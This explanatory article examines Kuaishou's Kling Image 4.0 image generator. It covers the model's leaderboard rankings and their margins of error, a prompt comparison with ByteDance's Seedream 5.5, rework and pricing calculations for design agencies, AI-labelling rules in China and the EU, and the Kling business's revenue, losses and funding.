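Interface design here means mock-ups of screens for apps, websites and cars. Artificial Analysis lists sample prompts from June, and several are very specific. One describes a white dashboard with a header in 20-point Helvetica, a smaller subheader, and a faint logo that partly covers the scrollbar. The dashboard has to include about 320 characters of English text, including a list of ten test names such as "GPQA Diamond" and "Terminal-Bench Hard". The firm has since changed its prompts, but if the current ones are similar, third place would be decent evidence that Kling can combine short English text with a precise layout.

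Kling's interface design ranking is less reliable than an overall ranking would be. Interface design is one of ten uses and gets only about a tenth of the votes, so its margin of error is about three times as wide. A margin of 9 points overall would be about 28 points here. Kuaishou also chose which category to report, and most models will rank higher in their best of ten categories than they do overall, partly by luck. 杨 writes that Kling was also especially good at e-commerce design, which matters more to many of its customers, but doesn't give its rank there.

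### Other rankings

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was the highest-placed Chinese image generator on Arena, a separate voting site, for 23 to 29 November. The model, released about three weeks earlier, entered the ranking in 11th place with 1296 points. Kling Image 4.0 therefore can't have been in the top eleven that week. It may have ranked lower, or it may not have been eligible yet, because Arena lists a new model only after it has collected enough votes.

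Seedream's score of 1296 doesn't mean it is better than Sunburst, which scored 1195, because the scores come from two sites with different scales, voters and prompts. The sites can also rank models in a different order. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* announced second place for a model that Artificial Analysis ranked fifth for text-to-image in September.

On a third site, Design Arena, the top Chinese model for both generation and editing was yet another one, SenseTime's SenseNova U1 Pro, which offered native 8K before Kling did. It placed sixth overall in both rankings, according to EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026). EconoTimes based the article on a supplied report, so the article is closer to a company announcement than to an independent check.

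Companies quote the rankings in which they place highest, so someone who read only the headlines could conclude that Kling, Seedream and SenseNova were each the best image model in China. The claim that Kling Image 4.0 ranks sixth will be much more convincing if the model also does well on Arena once it has enough votes there.

### Kling and Seedream 5.5 with the same prompt

Seedream 5.5 is probably Kling's closest competitor. ByteDance released it eight days before Kling Image 4.0 and, like Kuaishou, sells both image and video generation. 陈 (2026) gave both models the same prompt and compared the results in *可灵为何开始发力“图片”？*, an article for the Chinese business site TMTPost.

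The prompt describes a woman in a space station cabin drinking from a water pouch, which she squeezes with her right hand. Her visor is up, and a ceiling lamp lights one side of her face. A round window on the right shows the curve of the Earth with a golden band of sunlit air along its edge.

| Instruction | Kling Image 4.0 | Seedream 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Water pouch in the right hand | Followed, but the pose is unnatural | Followed, with a more convincing drinking action |
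| Writing on the pouch | Followed | Followed |
| Chinese flag on the left arm | On the right arm | Followed |
| Visor tilted back | Misaligned, and looks like plastic | No fault reported |
| Strong light from one side | Followed | Not followed |
| Round window | Followed | Oval |
| Three floating drops of water | Too many | Too many |
| Golden band around the Earth | Not followed | Not followed |

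陈 also found that Kling's face looked clearly AI-generated, while Seedream's looked more real. The overall verdict was a small lead for Seedream.

The two models followed the instructions about equally well. Kling got the light and the window right, while Seedream got the flag and probably the visor right. Kling may have got the flag wrong because the left arm of a person facing the viewer is on the right side of the picture, which image models often confuse. Seedream leads mainly because its face and movement look more natural. This is awkward for Kuaishou, which lists realism first among its upgrades, and it is consistent with the slight flaws in realism that 毕 noticed in Zhidx's portrait.

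Neither model drew exactly three drops, the kind of counting mistake that BizGenEval tests for.

One prompt is very weak evidence about which model is better. If people preferred Kling's picture for 60% of all prompts, a test with a single prompt would still favour Seedream 40% of the time. Reducing the margin of error on the win rate to six percentage points would take about 270 prompts. 陈 also knew which model had made which picture, and doesn't say how many images each model generated. The table is useful mainly as a list of things to check when comparing the models.

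### Functions on paper

A customer who needs a particular function may not care about a small difference in preference. The next table compares what Kuaishou announced with its rivals' strongest alternatives.

| Function | Kling Image 4.0 | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum resolution | 8K | SenseNova U1 Pro: up to 8K; Seedream 5.5: 4K |
| Transparent backgrounds | Not announced | Seedream 5.5 and Qwen-Image-2.1: yes |
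| Connected image sets | Up to 10 | Seedream 4.0: up to 15, counting reference images |
| Text | Up to 2,000 characters; over 70 fonts | GPT Image 2: almost perfect scores on prompts averaging 744 Chinese characters |
| Access | Website and API | Qwen-Image-2.1: customers can also download the model |

Kling's clearest advantage over Seedream 5.5 is resolution, and its clearest disadvantage is that it can't generate transparent backgrounds. An ordinary digital picture stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. The RGBA format allows transparency by adding a fourth, alpha, for how opaque the pixel is. When the picture is placed on a new background, a pixel with an alpha of 1 hides the background, one with 0 is invisible, and values in between blend the two. With a transparent background, the shop owner could generate a teapot once and put it on a white product page, a red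 holiday banner and a photograph of a kitchen.

Without this format, someone has to cut the teapot out of its background afterwards. Software does this well for solid objects with sharp edges, but steam, glass and hair are partly see-through and usually keep some of the old background. A model that generates alpha directly can in principle avoid the problem. According to 陈, Qwen-Image-2.1 can both generate and edit transparent pictures.

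For an online shop with hundreds of products, transparent backgrounds could easily be more useful than 8K output. Kling's separate layers for text and images might serve a similar purpose on long pages, if users can export the layers.

陈 also says both companies have improved repeated editing, in which a user makes one change after another while the rest of the picture stays the same. The astronaut test included no edits, so it doesn't show which model does this better.

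The text row compares Kuaishou's advertised limit for Kling with the results of OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on *UltraText Bench*. For long Chinese texts, the evidence for GPT Image 2 is better, even though Kling's advertised limit is higher.

### What the voters never see

Most of Kling's headline features don't affect its ranking. Artificial Analysis shows every picture at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, about 3% as many as in a standard 8K frame. If a model can't generate pictures that small, the firm uses the smallest size available and shrinks the result. Laguilles lists 2K as Kling's smallest output, so voters probably saw shrunken 2K pictures.

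Shrinking a picture can also hide mistakes. A wrong stroke in a small character or a distorted face in a crowd may be invisible at 1,024 pixels but obvious on a poster. The ranking could therefore make a model look better or worse than it would at full size, depending on whether its fine detail is correct.

The ranking doesn't test image sets either. Each model makes one picture per prompt, so it isn't penalized if its characters would change from frame to frame. The square format excludes long product pages, and because all the prompts are in English, the votes provide little evidence of how well the models handle Chinese text. Artificial Analysis plans a separate ranking for new pictures based on reference images, which would be closer to what a shop does with a photograph of its own teapot.

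People can also prefer a picture with an error, such as an attractive poster with one wrong digit in the price. The hints and the minimum viewing time should reduce this problem, but the firm counts only the evaluator's preference.

Professionals don't always choose the model with the highest score. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes tests in which 13 production professionals judged leading models. Everypixel, a company that sells image tools, ran the tests before Kling Image 4.0 came out. The professionals favoured GPT Image 2 for precise commercial work, although it was slower, and Qwen Image 2 for controlled editing. They recommended FLUX.2 [klein] for trying out ideas quickly, although its best version was only 79th on Artificial Analysis's September list.

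In the same tests, GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, but had no statistically clear advantage when evaluators compared its images directly with the photographs. When image quality is this high, a few dozen Elo points probably matter less to a design team than whether the model can keep a bottle's label unchanged through five rounds of edits, which none of these rankings measures.

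## How much work is left before an agency can publish the images?

A high leaderboard rank means that people like a model's pictures. Before an agency can publish them, the client must also approve them, the printer must accept the files and a lawyer must have no objection. In its press release, Kling AI (2026) claims that Kling Image 4.0 brings image generation "closer to production-grade delivery" and that image sets reduce the need to generate and adjust pictures one by one. Laguilles uses a slightly stronger phrase, "production-ready visuals with less reworking".

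Kling AI's claim of "closer" is hard to dispute because it gives no starting point and no measurement, such as the hours a campaign takes or the share of images a designer throws away. The claim is easier to assess if we divide rework into five kinds and check which ones the new functions reduce.

| Work | Example for the teapot shop | What Kling Image 4.0 adds | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded attempts | The handle is on the wrong side | Image sets, longer prompts, layout guidance from references | Choosing and regenerating |
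| Corrections | One wrong word in a headline | Editing of words, fonts and parts of a picture | Checking that nothing else changed |
| Fact checks | "Dishwasher safe" | Nothing announced | Every claim on the page |
| File preparation | Colours for a printing press | 8K output; text and image layers on long pages | Colour profile, margins, print format |
| Legal clearance | A font, a face, an AI label | Nothing announced | Nearly all of it |

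The new functions mostly help with the first two, which are the parts designers complain about but not necessarily the ones that take longest.

### Discarded attempts

The following example uses assumed figures, since nobody has published a success rate for Kling Image 4.0. Suppose an agency needs ten images, and each one is usable with probability p = 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are usable is

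0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about two sets in three contain at least one bad image. What this costs depends on how the agency replaces it:

- If the designer regenerates only the failures, each place in the set takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average. Ten places take 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 images.
- If the designer repeats the whole set until all ten images are good, it takes 1 ÷ p¹⁰ sets on average, or 2.9 sets. That is about 29 images.

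The gap grows very quickly as the model gets less reliable.

| Chance that an image is usable | All ten usable | Images needed, replacing failures | Images needed, repeating sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 10.1 | 11 |
| 95% | 60% | 10.5 | 17 |
| 90% | 35% | 11.1 | 29 |
| 80% | 11% | 12.5 | 93 |
| 70% | 3% | 14.3 | 354 |

If 70% of the images are usable, a designer would keep those and replace the rest rather than generate 354 images to get a set of ten with no rejects. That makes the set function a way to produce a first draft.

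Failures within a set are related, because the images come from one prompt and probably one plan. For a given average, this makes complete sets more common. Suppose 8% of sets get the brief wrong and all ten images are unusable, while each image in the other 92% has about a 97.8% chance of being usable. The average is still 90%, but now 74% of sets are complete, and regenerating whole sets until one is complete takes only about 14 images on average.

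Errors are a problem if they recur on the next attempt. If the shop owner uploads only a front view of the teapot, the model has to invent the back and will probably get it wrong in every set. More attempts won't fix that, but a second photograph might.

A replacement image also has to match the nine the designer kept, which is difficult because faces already drifted within sets in the public tests. If a replacement matches only 70% of the time, the total rises from 11.1 to about 11.4 images, still far below 29. The more serious problem is an image that looks fine until the designer puts it next to the others.

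Better control over the first attempt would help more than any replacement strategy. 毕 tried one promising method, giving the model a crude pencil-style sketch of a bride walking towards the groom on her father's arm. The model turned it into a realistic photograph with the right people in the right places, but added chairs, flowers and guests that weren't in the drawing. An art director could use such sketches to settle a composition before spending time on variations, although a client may not want the additions.

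Kuaishou itself expects customers to need several attempts. In Kling AI's July budgeting guide for its video models, *Kling 3.0 Credit Cost* (2026), the company advises creators to count retries and review cycles as part of production.

### Corrections, facts and files

An image with one wrong word is still usable if the designer can fix the word. Suppose editing can rescue six in ten of the failed images in the example. The usable share would rise from 90% to 96%, and the chance of a complete set from 35% to 66%. Editing may save more work than a moderate improvement in the initial images. The evidence for editing is fairly good, since changes to words and fonts worked well in both hands-on tests. Larger edits are riskier because the model may alter things the client has already approved.

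Fact checking could take more work with this model. Leiphone notes in introducing its test that AI is starting to complete whole sets of visual designs on its own. This gives designers a starting point, but when the model also writes the copy, somebody has to verify its claims. In Leiphone's test, the model invented an origin for a sweet potato. A page with 30 statements about a product may mean 30 questions to the client. It is safer to paste approved copy into the prompt and tell the model to add nothing, because the reviewer then only has to compare the page with the approved text.

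Printing requires preparation that Kling AI's press release doesn't mention. Screens mix red, green and blue light, while most presses use cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink (CMYK), which can't reproduce some of the brightest colours on a screen. A colour profile, stored with the image file, describes how the file's numbers correspond to real colours. The designer uses it to convert the image for the inks and paper of a particular press, then checks what has changed. Colours like the cobalt blue and orange-red that 毕 chose for Zhidx's magazine poster can look duller in print.

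A poster also needs a bleed, a strip of extra picture that the printer trims off, often 3 mm on each side. If a headline runs close to the edge, the designer has to extend the background. Kling's separate image-expansion function could do this. Kling sold it through its API in May 2026 for $0.028 per use, according to Kling AI's price list.

Printers usually want a PDF or TIFF, preferably with vector text, which stays sharp at any size. It is still unknown whether Kling's text layers can provide this. If they can't, many agencies will prefer to generate the picture without text and add the words in their usual software. For a simple poster, that takes a designer a few minutes and avoids misspellings by the generator.

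### What would the images cost?

Searches in early December 2026 found no price for Kling Image 4.0, in credits or through the API, at any resolution. The latest price list found is Kling AI's from 29 May, when Image 3.0 Omni was the company's best image model. The table applies those prices to the example, assuming that each image in a set costs the same as an image generated on its own.

| Image 3.0 Omni, by API | Price per image | About 11 images | About 29 images |
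|---|---|---|---|
| 1K or 2K | $0.028 | $0.31 | $0.80 |
| 4K | $0.056 | $0.62 | $1.61 |

A 4K image has four times as many pixels as a 2K image of the same shape, but it cost only twice as much. We can't work out what Kuaishou charges for 8K from that.

Subscriptions were cheaper per image. Kling AI equates one credit with one image in its July plan table but doesn't state the resolution. The prices below are for monthly renewals because the first month was discounted.

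| Plan | Monthly price | Credits | Price per image at one credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $8.80 | 660 | 1.3 cents |
| Pro | $32.56 | 3,000 | 1.1 cents |
| Premier | $80.96 | 8,000 | 1.0 cents |
| Ultra | $159.99 | 26,000 | 0.6 cents |

At that rate, a Standard subscription would cover about 59 finished sets a month if the designer replaced only failed images, or 23 if they repeated whole sets. According to Kling AI, unused monthly credits expired, while separately purchased credits lasted two years. An agency with one large campaign every few months might have done better buying credits separately, at 1.25 to 1.5 cents each.

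The company also promised that failed generations wouldn't use up credits. This presumably covers only technical failures that produce no image, so an agency would still use credits on a flawed image, such as a teapot with two spouts.

These sums are small next to the cost of a person's time. If a designer costs $60 an hour and spends two minutes checking each image (both assumed), checking 11 images takes 22 minutes and costs $22. Checking all 29 takes nearly an hour and costs $57. A designer who rejects each set at the first bad image would check about 19 images, at a cost of $37. Even if an 8K image cost ten times the old 4K price, generating 29 of them would cost $16. An agency would therefore save much more with a model that is right more often than with one that is a few cents cheaper.

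### What professionals have found

Everypixel's study of professional use is the most relevant, though it doesn't include Kling. In one of two tests that Rebules describes for the company, four professional evaluators assessed 34 GPT Image 2 images across 13 categories of use in May 2026. They gave the model an average of 9.8 out of 10 for following the prompt and considered nine categories ready for production without further editing.

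That is encouraging for image generators in general, since professionals will sometimes accept AI images as they are. But 34 images over 13 categories is fewer than three per category on average. If 70% of a model's images were usable, three in a row would still be usable 34% of the time, so a category could easily pass by luck. Images in the remaining four categories needed work even with one of the strongest models available.

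The blind test in August was larger. Thirteen professionals made 863 comparisons among real photographs and images from GPT Image 2, Qwen Image 2 and FLUX.2 Klein 9B, across 48 commercial scenes. Asked which picture looked more plausible as a photograph, they chose the real photograph in only 51.7% of direct comparisons with GPT Image 2.

If Everypixel spread the 863 comparisons evenly over the six possible pairings, each pairing got about 144, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The test could therefore have missed a modest advantage for either side. It also measured preference, not the time needed for corrections.

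Everypixel has a commercial interest in the results, because it offers the tested AI models in its own app and the article links to them there. Its main advice, to use several models for different stages of a job, suits a company that sells access to them. The advice is still plausible, because GPT Image 2 took about 40 to 90 seconds per image in the May test. At that speed, generating 11 images one after another would take 7 to 17 minutes, and 29 would take 19 to 43.

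No measurement of time saved supports the claim that Kling Image 4.0 reduces rework. The press release contains no such figure, and 毕 doesn't report how long any of Zhidx's tasks took. 毕 points out that generating a picture is usually only one part of a design, advertising or film job, and that changes to details and wording follow.

An agency could measure how much time Kling Image 4.0 saves by taking 20 past briefs, assigning half at random to Kling and half to its current tools, and recording the minutes from brief to approved file. That time has to include discarded images and fact checks, because almost any model would look fast if the trial timed only the successful generation. With 20 briefs, the trial would detect a halving of the time more reliably than a 10% saving.

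### Commercial use and watermarks

In July 2026, Kling's free plan did not allow commercial use of images, according to Kling AI's plan table. All four paid plans allowed it and also let users remove the Kling brand watermark. The table predates Kling Image 4.0 and covers subscriptions, not the API. The company warns that its plan rules can change, so an agency should save a copy of the terms that apply on the day it generates a campaign.

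Kling's permission for commercial use doesn't give the customer rights that belong to someone else, and the plan table includes no promise to pay if a third party sues. An agency couldn't safely publish several of the pictures in the public tests without permission, including the game character in Bruce Lee's suit and the storyboard based on a film still. Both are reasonable tests of a model, but using them in an advertisement would probably require permission from the owners of the game or the film, and from whoever controls the use of Bruce Lee's image.

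Uploading a sample of lettering raises a similar question, because many font licences restrict copying or adapting the design. Agencies will also want written consent from any real person shown in a reference photograph.

### Labels in China and the European Union

Kling's images may still legally need an AI label after the brand watermark is removed, depending on where they appear. Under China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, the company providing the generator must put a visible notice on realistic images that could mislead the public. It must also store a hidden label in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

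The accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, requires the visible lettering to be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side is long. On a standard 8K frame, that is 216 pixels, large enough that a designer has to plan around it.

A customer may ask for a file without the visible notice. The provider can supply one after making the customer's labelling duties clear in the user agreement, and must keep a record for at least six months. The customer must then declare the image as AI-generated when posting it online. Online platforms also check the metadata and add their own notice if they find the hidden label. Design software can strip metadata when exporting a file, so an agency should check the final version. The rules prohibit maliciously deleting or hiding labels.

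Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the generator's provider must mark its output in a form that software can detect, and the agency must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A less intrusive disclosure is enough for evidently artistic or fictional works.

An invented teapot on an invented table probably isn't a deepfake, but a realistic picture of the shop's actual teapot in a famous café where nobody photographed it comes much closer to being one. Ordinary product advertising falls between these cases, and the definition doesn't clearly settle whether it counts. Adding a short "AI-generated image" notice is a small burden compared with the maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever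 is lower for small and medium-sized businesses).

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed giving providers more time to add machine-readable marks to systems on the market by then, but that extension would be hard to apply to a model released in November. The Act can also cover companies outside the EU if people use the output there, so a Chinese agency making a poster for Berlin can't assume that following Chinese rules is enough. Lawyers should check both sets of rules for recent amendments before a campaign starts.

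## Why is a video-generation business investing in images?

Video creators usually start from still pictures, so a video service with a weak image generator sends its customers elsewhere for the first step. This is probably the main reason Kuaishou built Kling Image 4.0. TMTPost argues instead that Kling is losing to ByteDance in video and needs a second market. That is partly true, but Kuaishou was selling image generation well before it fell behind in video.

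### From Kolors to Image 4.0

Kuaishou originally had two product lines, Kolors (可图) for images and Kling for video. According to 陈, Kling, released in June 2024, was the first realistic video generator of its type that the public could try. ByteDance's first Seedance video model came out a year later. In February 2026 the Kling 3.0 series replaced the Kolors line and brought image generation into a shared design.

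Kling AI's *Kling Blog* lists March 2026 guides to native 4K output, image sets and partial edits in the 3.0 image models. Image 4.0 has since extended all three features. The merger didn't help in blind votes, where Image 3.0 Omni ranked below the older Kolors 2.1.

The next video model, Kling 4.0, went to invited testers on 28 September. According to 钛媒体's *可灵AI全新Kling 4.0开启内测，4.0 Flash已开放体验* (2026), it can generate clips of up to 30 seconds in one generation, supports up to ten keyframes, and outputs 4K or 1080p video with 10-bit colour, which has 1,024 levels per channel instead of the usual 256. A faster and cheaper version, Kling 4.0 Flash, was available immediately.

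The full release followed on 15 October (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). 爱范儿 reported that the API opened on 21 October, but *快手三季报B面* (每日经济新闻 [National Business Daily], 2026) gives 28 October for business customers and developers worldwide, so it may have opened in two stages. Image 4.0 followed about a month after the video model that can use its pictures.

### How a still becomes a video

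Pictures leave a video model much less to invent than a written prompt does. There are two ways to use them:

- A reference image shows what a person, object or place looks like. It doesn't have to appear in the video itself.
- A keyframe is a picture that the video should match at a particular moment. The model generates the movement between one keyframe and the next.

If a user spaces ten keyframes evenly over 30 seconds, including the first and last frames, the nine gaps between them are about 3.3 seconds each.

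Stills also let a director approve the look of a shot before paying for any movement. Suppose a generated clip has a one in three chance of looking right and, independently, a one in two chance of moving right. Someone who works from text alone will need six clips on average to get a good one. Someone who starts with stills will need three pictures to get the look, then two clips to get the movement, provided the video keeps the look of the approved picture. (The probabilities are made up, but the saving is real whenever a picture costs much less than a clip.)

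Mistakes in the stills also carry over into the video. If an actress's nose differs slightly between the fourth and fifth keyframes, the video model has to turn one face into the other in about three seconds. The small changes in faces that Leiphone found in its storyboard would therefore matter more if the storyboard were made into a video.

Kuaishou hasn't announced a direct connection between the ten-image sets and the ten-keyframe limit, though the two seem well suited to each other. The press release on LiveNews.co.nz mentions Kling 4.0 only as a recent launch. The closest evidence is in 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), which describes two additions to Kling's creative platform. One is a canvas where users arrange source material and results and link them as nodes, with help from an AI agent. The other is a timeline that combines several kinds of reference material. A user can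 probably move a finished picture into a video project there without downloading it, but no source found by early December says a whole set can fill the keyframe slots in one step.

A storyboard isn't always a good list of keyframes. Leiphone's storyboard goes from two women on a beach to an envelope that fills the frame. A film editor would cut between them, but if Kling 4.0 treats keyframes as points in one continuous shot, it would have to generate a camera movement to connect them. Until Kuaishou explains how the model handles keyframes, it is safer to use each storyboard picture as the first frame of its own short clip and edit the clips together.

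### What Kling earns

Kuaishou doesn't report image revenue separately. As 陈 points out, images and video share the same subscriptions, credits and API billing, so outsiders can't calculate how much revenue Image 4.0 adds. Video probably brings in more because it uses more computing power.

The figures for Kling as a whole cover the first half of 2026 and come from Kuaishou's accounts, as reported in 财联社's *可灵AI拟启动港股上市，融资至少10亿美元* (2026). The group totals for those two quarters come from Kuaishou's first- and second-quarter results (2026). The 2025 figures come from The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months*.

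| Quarter | Kling revenue (yuan) | Growth over a year | Group revenue (yuan) | Kling's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Over 300 million | Not given | 35.6 billion | 0.8% |
| Q1 2026 | Over 650 million | Over 300% | 33.7 billion | 1.9% |
| Q2 2026 | Over 850 million | Over 200% | 35.5 billion | 2.4% |
| Q3 2026 | Not published | Not published | 31.6 billion | Unknown |

Kuaishou gave no revenue figure for Kling in its announcement for the third quarter of 2026, as 凤凰网财经 noted in *从狂赚45亿到巨亏近10亿，互联网巨头股价大跌76%* (2026). Brokers had expected about 850 million yuan, the same as in the second quarter, according to 象先志's DoNews opinion column *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* (2026).

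The accounts neither confirm nor rule out that estimate, because Kuaishou includes Kling in "other services", along with e-commerce and games. Revenue in that category grew by only 1.5%, or about 90 million yuan. If Kling's revenue rose from 300 million to 850 million yuan, revenue from the rest of the category must have fallen by about 460 million.

Kling's growth may already have slowed in the spring. 财联社 reports that its annual run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was close to US$500 million in March. Second-quarter revenue was 850 million yuan, which also works out to about US$500 million a year. Monthly revenue from April to June was therefore probably not much higher than in March, unless Kuaishou's run rate includes money that its accounts don't yet count as revenue.

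Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, told analysts on 19 November that Kling's gross billings had risen after the full release of Kling 4.0, 罗 reports, with growth from both API customers and professional subscribers. But that release came two weeks after the third quarter ended, so the rise doesn't show how the quarter went. Billings also normally count the full price of an annual subscription when the customer pays, while revenue spreads it over twelve months.

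#### A few large customers

More detail comes from figures that a reporter for National Business Daily obtained in August. Kling didn't respond to questions about the financial data.

| Measure | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API's share of revenue | About 30% | About 60% |
| Overseas share of revenue | About 60% | Nearly 80% |

A few very large customers provided more than 80% of API revenue in early 2026. Since the API brought in about 60% of Kling's total revenue, these customers accounted for about half of it. Eight of the ten largest customers from January to May were outside China. They included video-generation apps, AI infrastructure companies and older businesses adopting AI. In April, three large overseas customers spent less on Kling's API because of competition.

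Kling told National Business Daily that it and its large customers depend on each other, and that these customers are platforms used by countless individual creators. This protects Kling somewhat from a fall in demand, since thousands of creators won't all stop at once, but less from a rival model, because one platform can switch all its creators' requests to a cheaper supplier. An investor quoted under a pseudonym in the same article expects customers to divide their work among models if prices differ.

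Images could reduce Kling's dependence on a few platforms if they attract smaller customers, such as online shops that never make videos. Selling images to those same platforms would help much less.

Language support may help Kling attract customers abroad. 陈, citing the app-data firm Sensor Tower, lists the United States as Kling's largest overseas market in the second quarter, with 32% of overseas revenue, followed by Japan, South Korea, Britain and Germany. The languages announced for Image 4.0 include the main language of each of these countries except Germany.

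### Is Kling retreating from video?

In May 2026, Seedance accounted for more than 80% of daily computing use in text-to-video and Kling for about 14%. 陈 argues in TMTPost that Kling can't close that gap quickly, so it has moved into images, where it has a better chance. 陈 adds that staying out of images would risk losing customers for all kinds of AI visuals.

The figures come from a third party that 陈 doesn't name, and computing use is an odd measure of market share. If Seedance needed twice as much computation for each second of video, its lead in seconds generated would be about 3 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. 陈 also doesn't say whether the figures cover the whole world or only China, which matters for a business that earns nearly 80% of its revenue abroad. The figures predate the full release of Kling 4.0 by five months.

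But other evidence also suggests Kling has lost ground in video. Kling 3.0 Pro led Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking in late February. By mid-November, newer models such as Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 were at the top and Kling 3.0 was outside the top 20, though Kling 4.0 wasn't ranked yet. 象先志 reports that Seedance reaches nearly 95% of China's short-drama industry (serials with episodes of a few minutes). Studios can use several models, so Kling could still reach more than 5%.

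Kuaishou was investing in images when its position in video was strong. It merged Kolors into Kling in the same month that Kling led the video ranking. By July 2025, a month after the first Seedance model, Kling's users had already made twice as many images as videos. The claim that Kling is turning from video to images is therefore the weaker part of the argument.

There is also no sign that Kuaishou is putting less effort into video, as it would if it were retreating. It released a major new video model a month before Image 4.0. In ITBear's transcript of the third-quarter earnings call, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), Cheng's prepared account of Kling's progress is about video, including a 4K animated feature and a film market in Toronto, and doesn't mention Image 4.0. The omission isn't surprising, because the quarter had ended seven weeks before the image launch,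 but video clearly remains the centre of the business.

Competition from ByteDance may still explain the timing. Seedream 5.5 came out eight days before Image 4.0, and Kuaishou has good reason to close gaps in its other products when a rival is courting its video customers. But Kuaishou can't have developed Image 4.0 in eight days, so the launch wasn't simply a response to Seedream 5.5.

Chen also objects, reasonably, that if ByteDance is clearly ahead in video and offers images on the same platform, an image model that is merely as good gives users little reason to switch to Kling. But another investor told National Business Daily that overseas copyright disputes had slowed the expansion of Seedance, ByteDance's video model, which gave Kling some time to win customers abroad.

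### Cheaper to make, cheaper to sell

陈 gives two more reasons for investing in images: they need less computation than video, and more kinds of businesses use them. Both reasons are sound. A 30-second clip at 24 frames per second has 720 frames. If the model compresses every four frames into one, it has to generate the equivalent of 180 pictures. At 1080p, that is about 11 times as much image data as one 8K still.

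Demand is also broader for images than for video. A shop may need hundreds of product pictures and no video, and games studios and advertisers use pictures at many stages of a project.

But low costs usually come with low prices. At the May API price of $0.028 for a 2K image from Image 3.0 Omni, Kling would have to sell about 445 million images in a quarter to add 10% to its second-quarter revenue. That is slightly more than all the images its users had made by July 2025. The number of users has more than doubled since then, to over 100 million by June 2026 according to 财联社, so such sales aren't impossible. Higher prices for 8K would also help. Still, images are unlikely to replace a large video customer's spending soon.

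Images are more valuable to Kling if they keep people on the platform until they need a video. That is the argument for a single workspace, where a user can make a character, place it in a scene and animate the result without moving files between services. In the earlier example, a director bought two clips and three pictures instead of six clips. Kling would probably earn less from that shot, but a director who can finish a film for less may make more films, or at least stay with Kling. 陈 attributes much of Seedance 2.0's success with film and advertising customers to their needing fewer attempts.

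A single workspace gives Kling little advantage over rivals, because ByteDance's Jimeng and the American service Runway also offer one. Good images are therefore closer to a requirement for staying in the market than a way to get ahead. ByteDance also owns the apps where many people publish their videos. Kling's overseas customers mostly post theirs on YouTube or Instagram, so Kling earns money from making the videos but not from the advertising around them.

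This seems the best explanation for the investment because it accounts for Kuaishou's long history of image models, the merger into one series and the work on a shared canvas, none of which requires a retreat from video. It would be wrong if Kuaishou's data showed that most image customers never make a video, but the company hasn't published anything on this.

### Losses, new money and a possible listing

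Kling needs new sources of revenue because it loses money. Kling lost 500 million yuan in 2024 and 1.9 billion in 2025, according to Kuaishou's filings, as reported by National Business Daily. A person familiar with the business told the newspaper that Kling should break even for a single quarter by the end of 2028.

Kling's parent, Kuaishou, can no longer absorb these losses as easily. It lost 959 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of 4.49 billion a year earlier, 凤凰网财经 reports. Falling advertising and live-streaming revenue caused much of the decline. Research and development costs also rose by about 1.5 billion yuan, mainly because of Kling. Kuaishou's shares fell 11.3% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026).

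Kuaishou plans capital spending of 26 billion yuan for 2026, more than twice the previous year's total, mostly on computing power for Kling and other large models. 每日经济新闻 reports that most of that spending took place in the first half and that Kling will rent more of its computing power from now on. The same kind of hardware can usually run both image and video models, so Kuaishou could sell images at little extra cost by using capacity that video leaves idle.

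Kling has also raised its own money. On 2 July, Kuaishou announced a financing round of up to 20.4 billion yuan for Beijing Kling, the company that now holds the business. The investors included technology groups, state funds and entertainment companies, according to *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026). The round closed on 30 October with 19.8 billion yuan, or US$2.9 billion. It fell short of the maximum because two companies belonging to the Middle Eastern investor BlueFive didn't pay in full, according to *可灵AI198亿元融资落地* (徐, 2026).

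Kuaishou still controls Kling and includes it in its accounts. After the funding round, the controlling shareholder, Lucky Labs, has 66.68% of the shares and 52.45% of the votes, according to 李 (2026) in *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生*. Lucky Labs appears to be Kuaishou's holding company for the business. Gai Kun, who became Kling's chief executive on 30 September, has 3.02% of the shares but 23.72% of the votes. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu each own less than 2%, so Alibaba now has a small stake in a competitor to its own Wan and Qwen models.

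The round valued Kling at US$17.9 billion, according to 东方财富网's *29亿美元到账 快手可灵投后估值179亿美元* (2026). That is about 36 times its annualised second-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect several more years of fast growth. Flat revenue would be a serious problem, and a new image model gives Kling another possible source of growth to show them. Losing senior engineers makes growth harder. 象先志 writes that 李晗, who was in charge of Kling's underlying models and algorithms, reportedly left on 18 November, the day after Image 4.0 came out and less than five months after taking the job.

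Kling has chosen banks for a Hong Kong stock market listing that could raise at least US$1 billion, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI reportedly picks banks for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). 财联社 names the banks as CICC, Goldman Sachs and UBS and expects an application in early 2027. These plans come from unnamed sources and could change, and Kling didn't respond to a request for comment. If Kling applies, its prospectus should show how much revenue depends on its largest customers, and may be the first document to show how much Kling earns from images.
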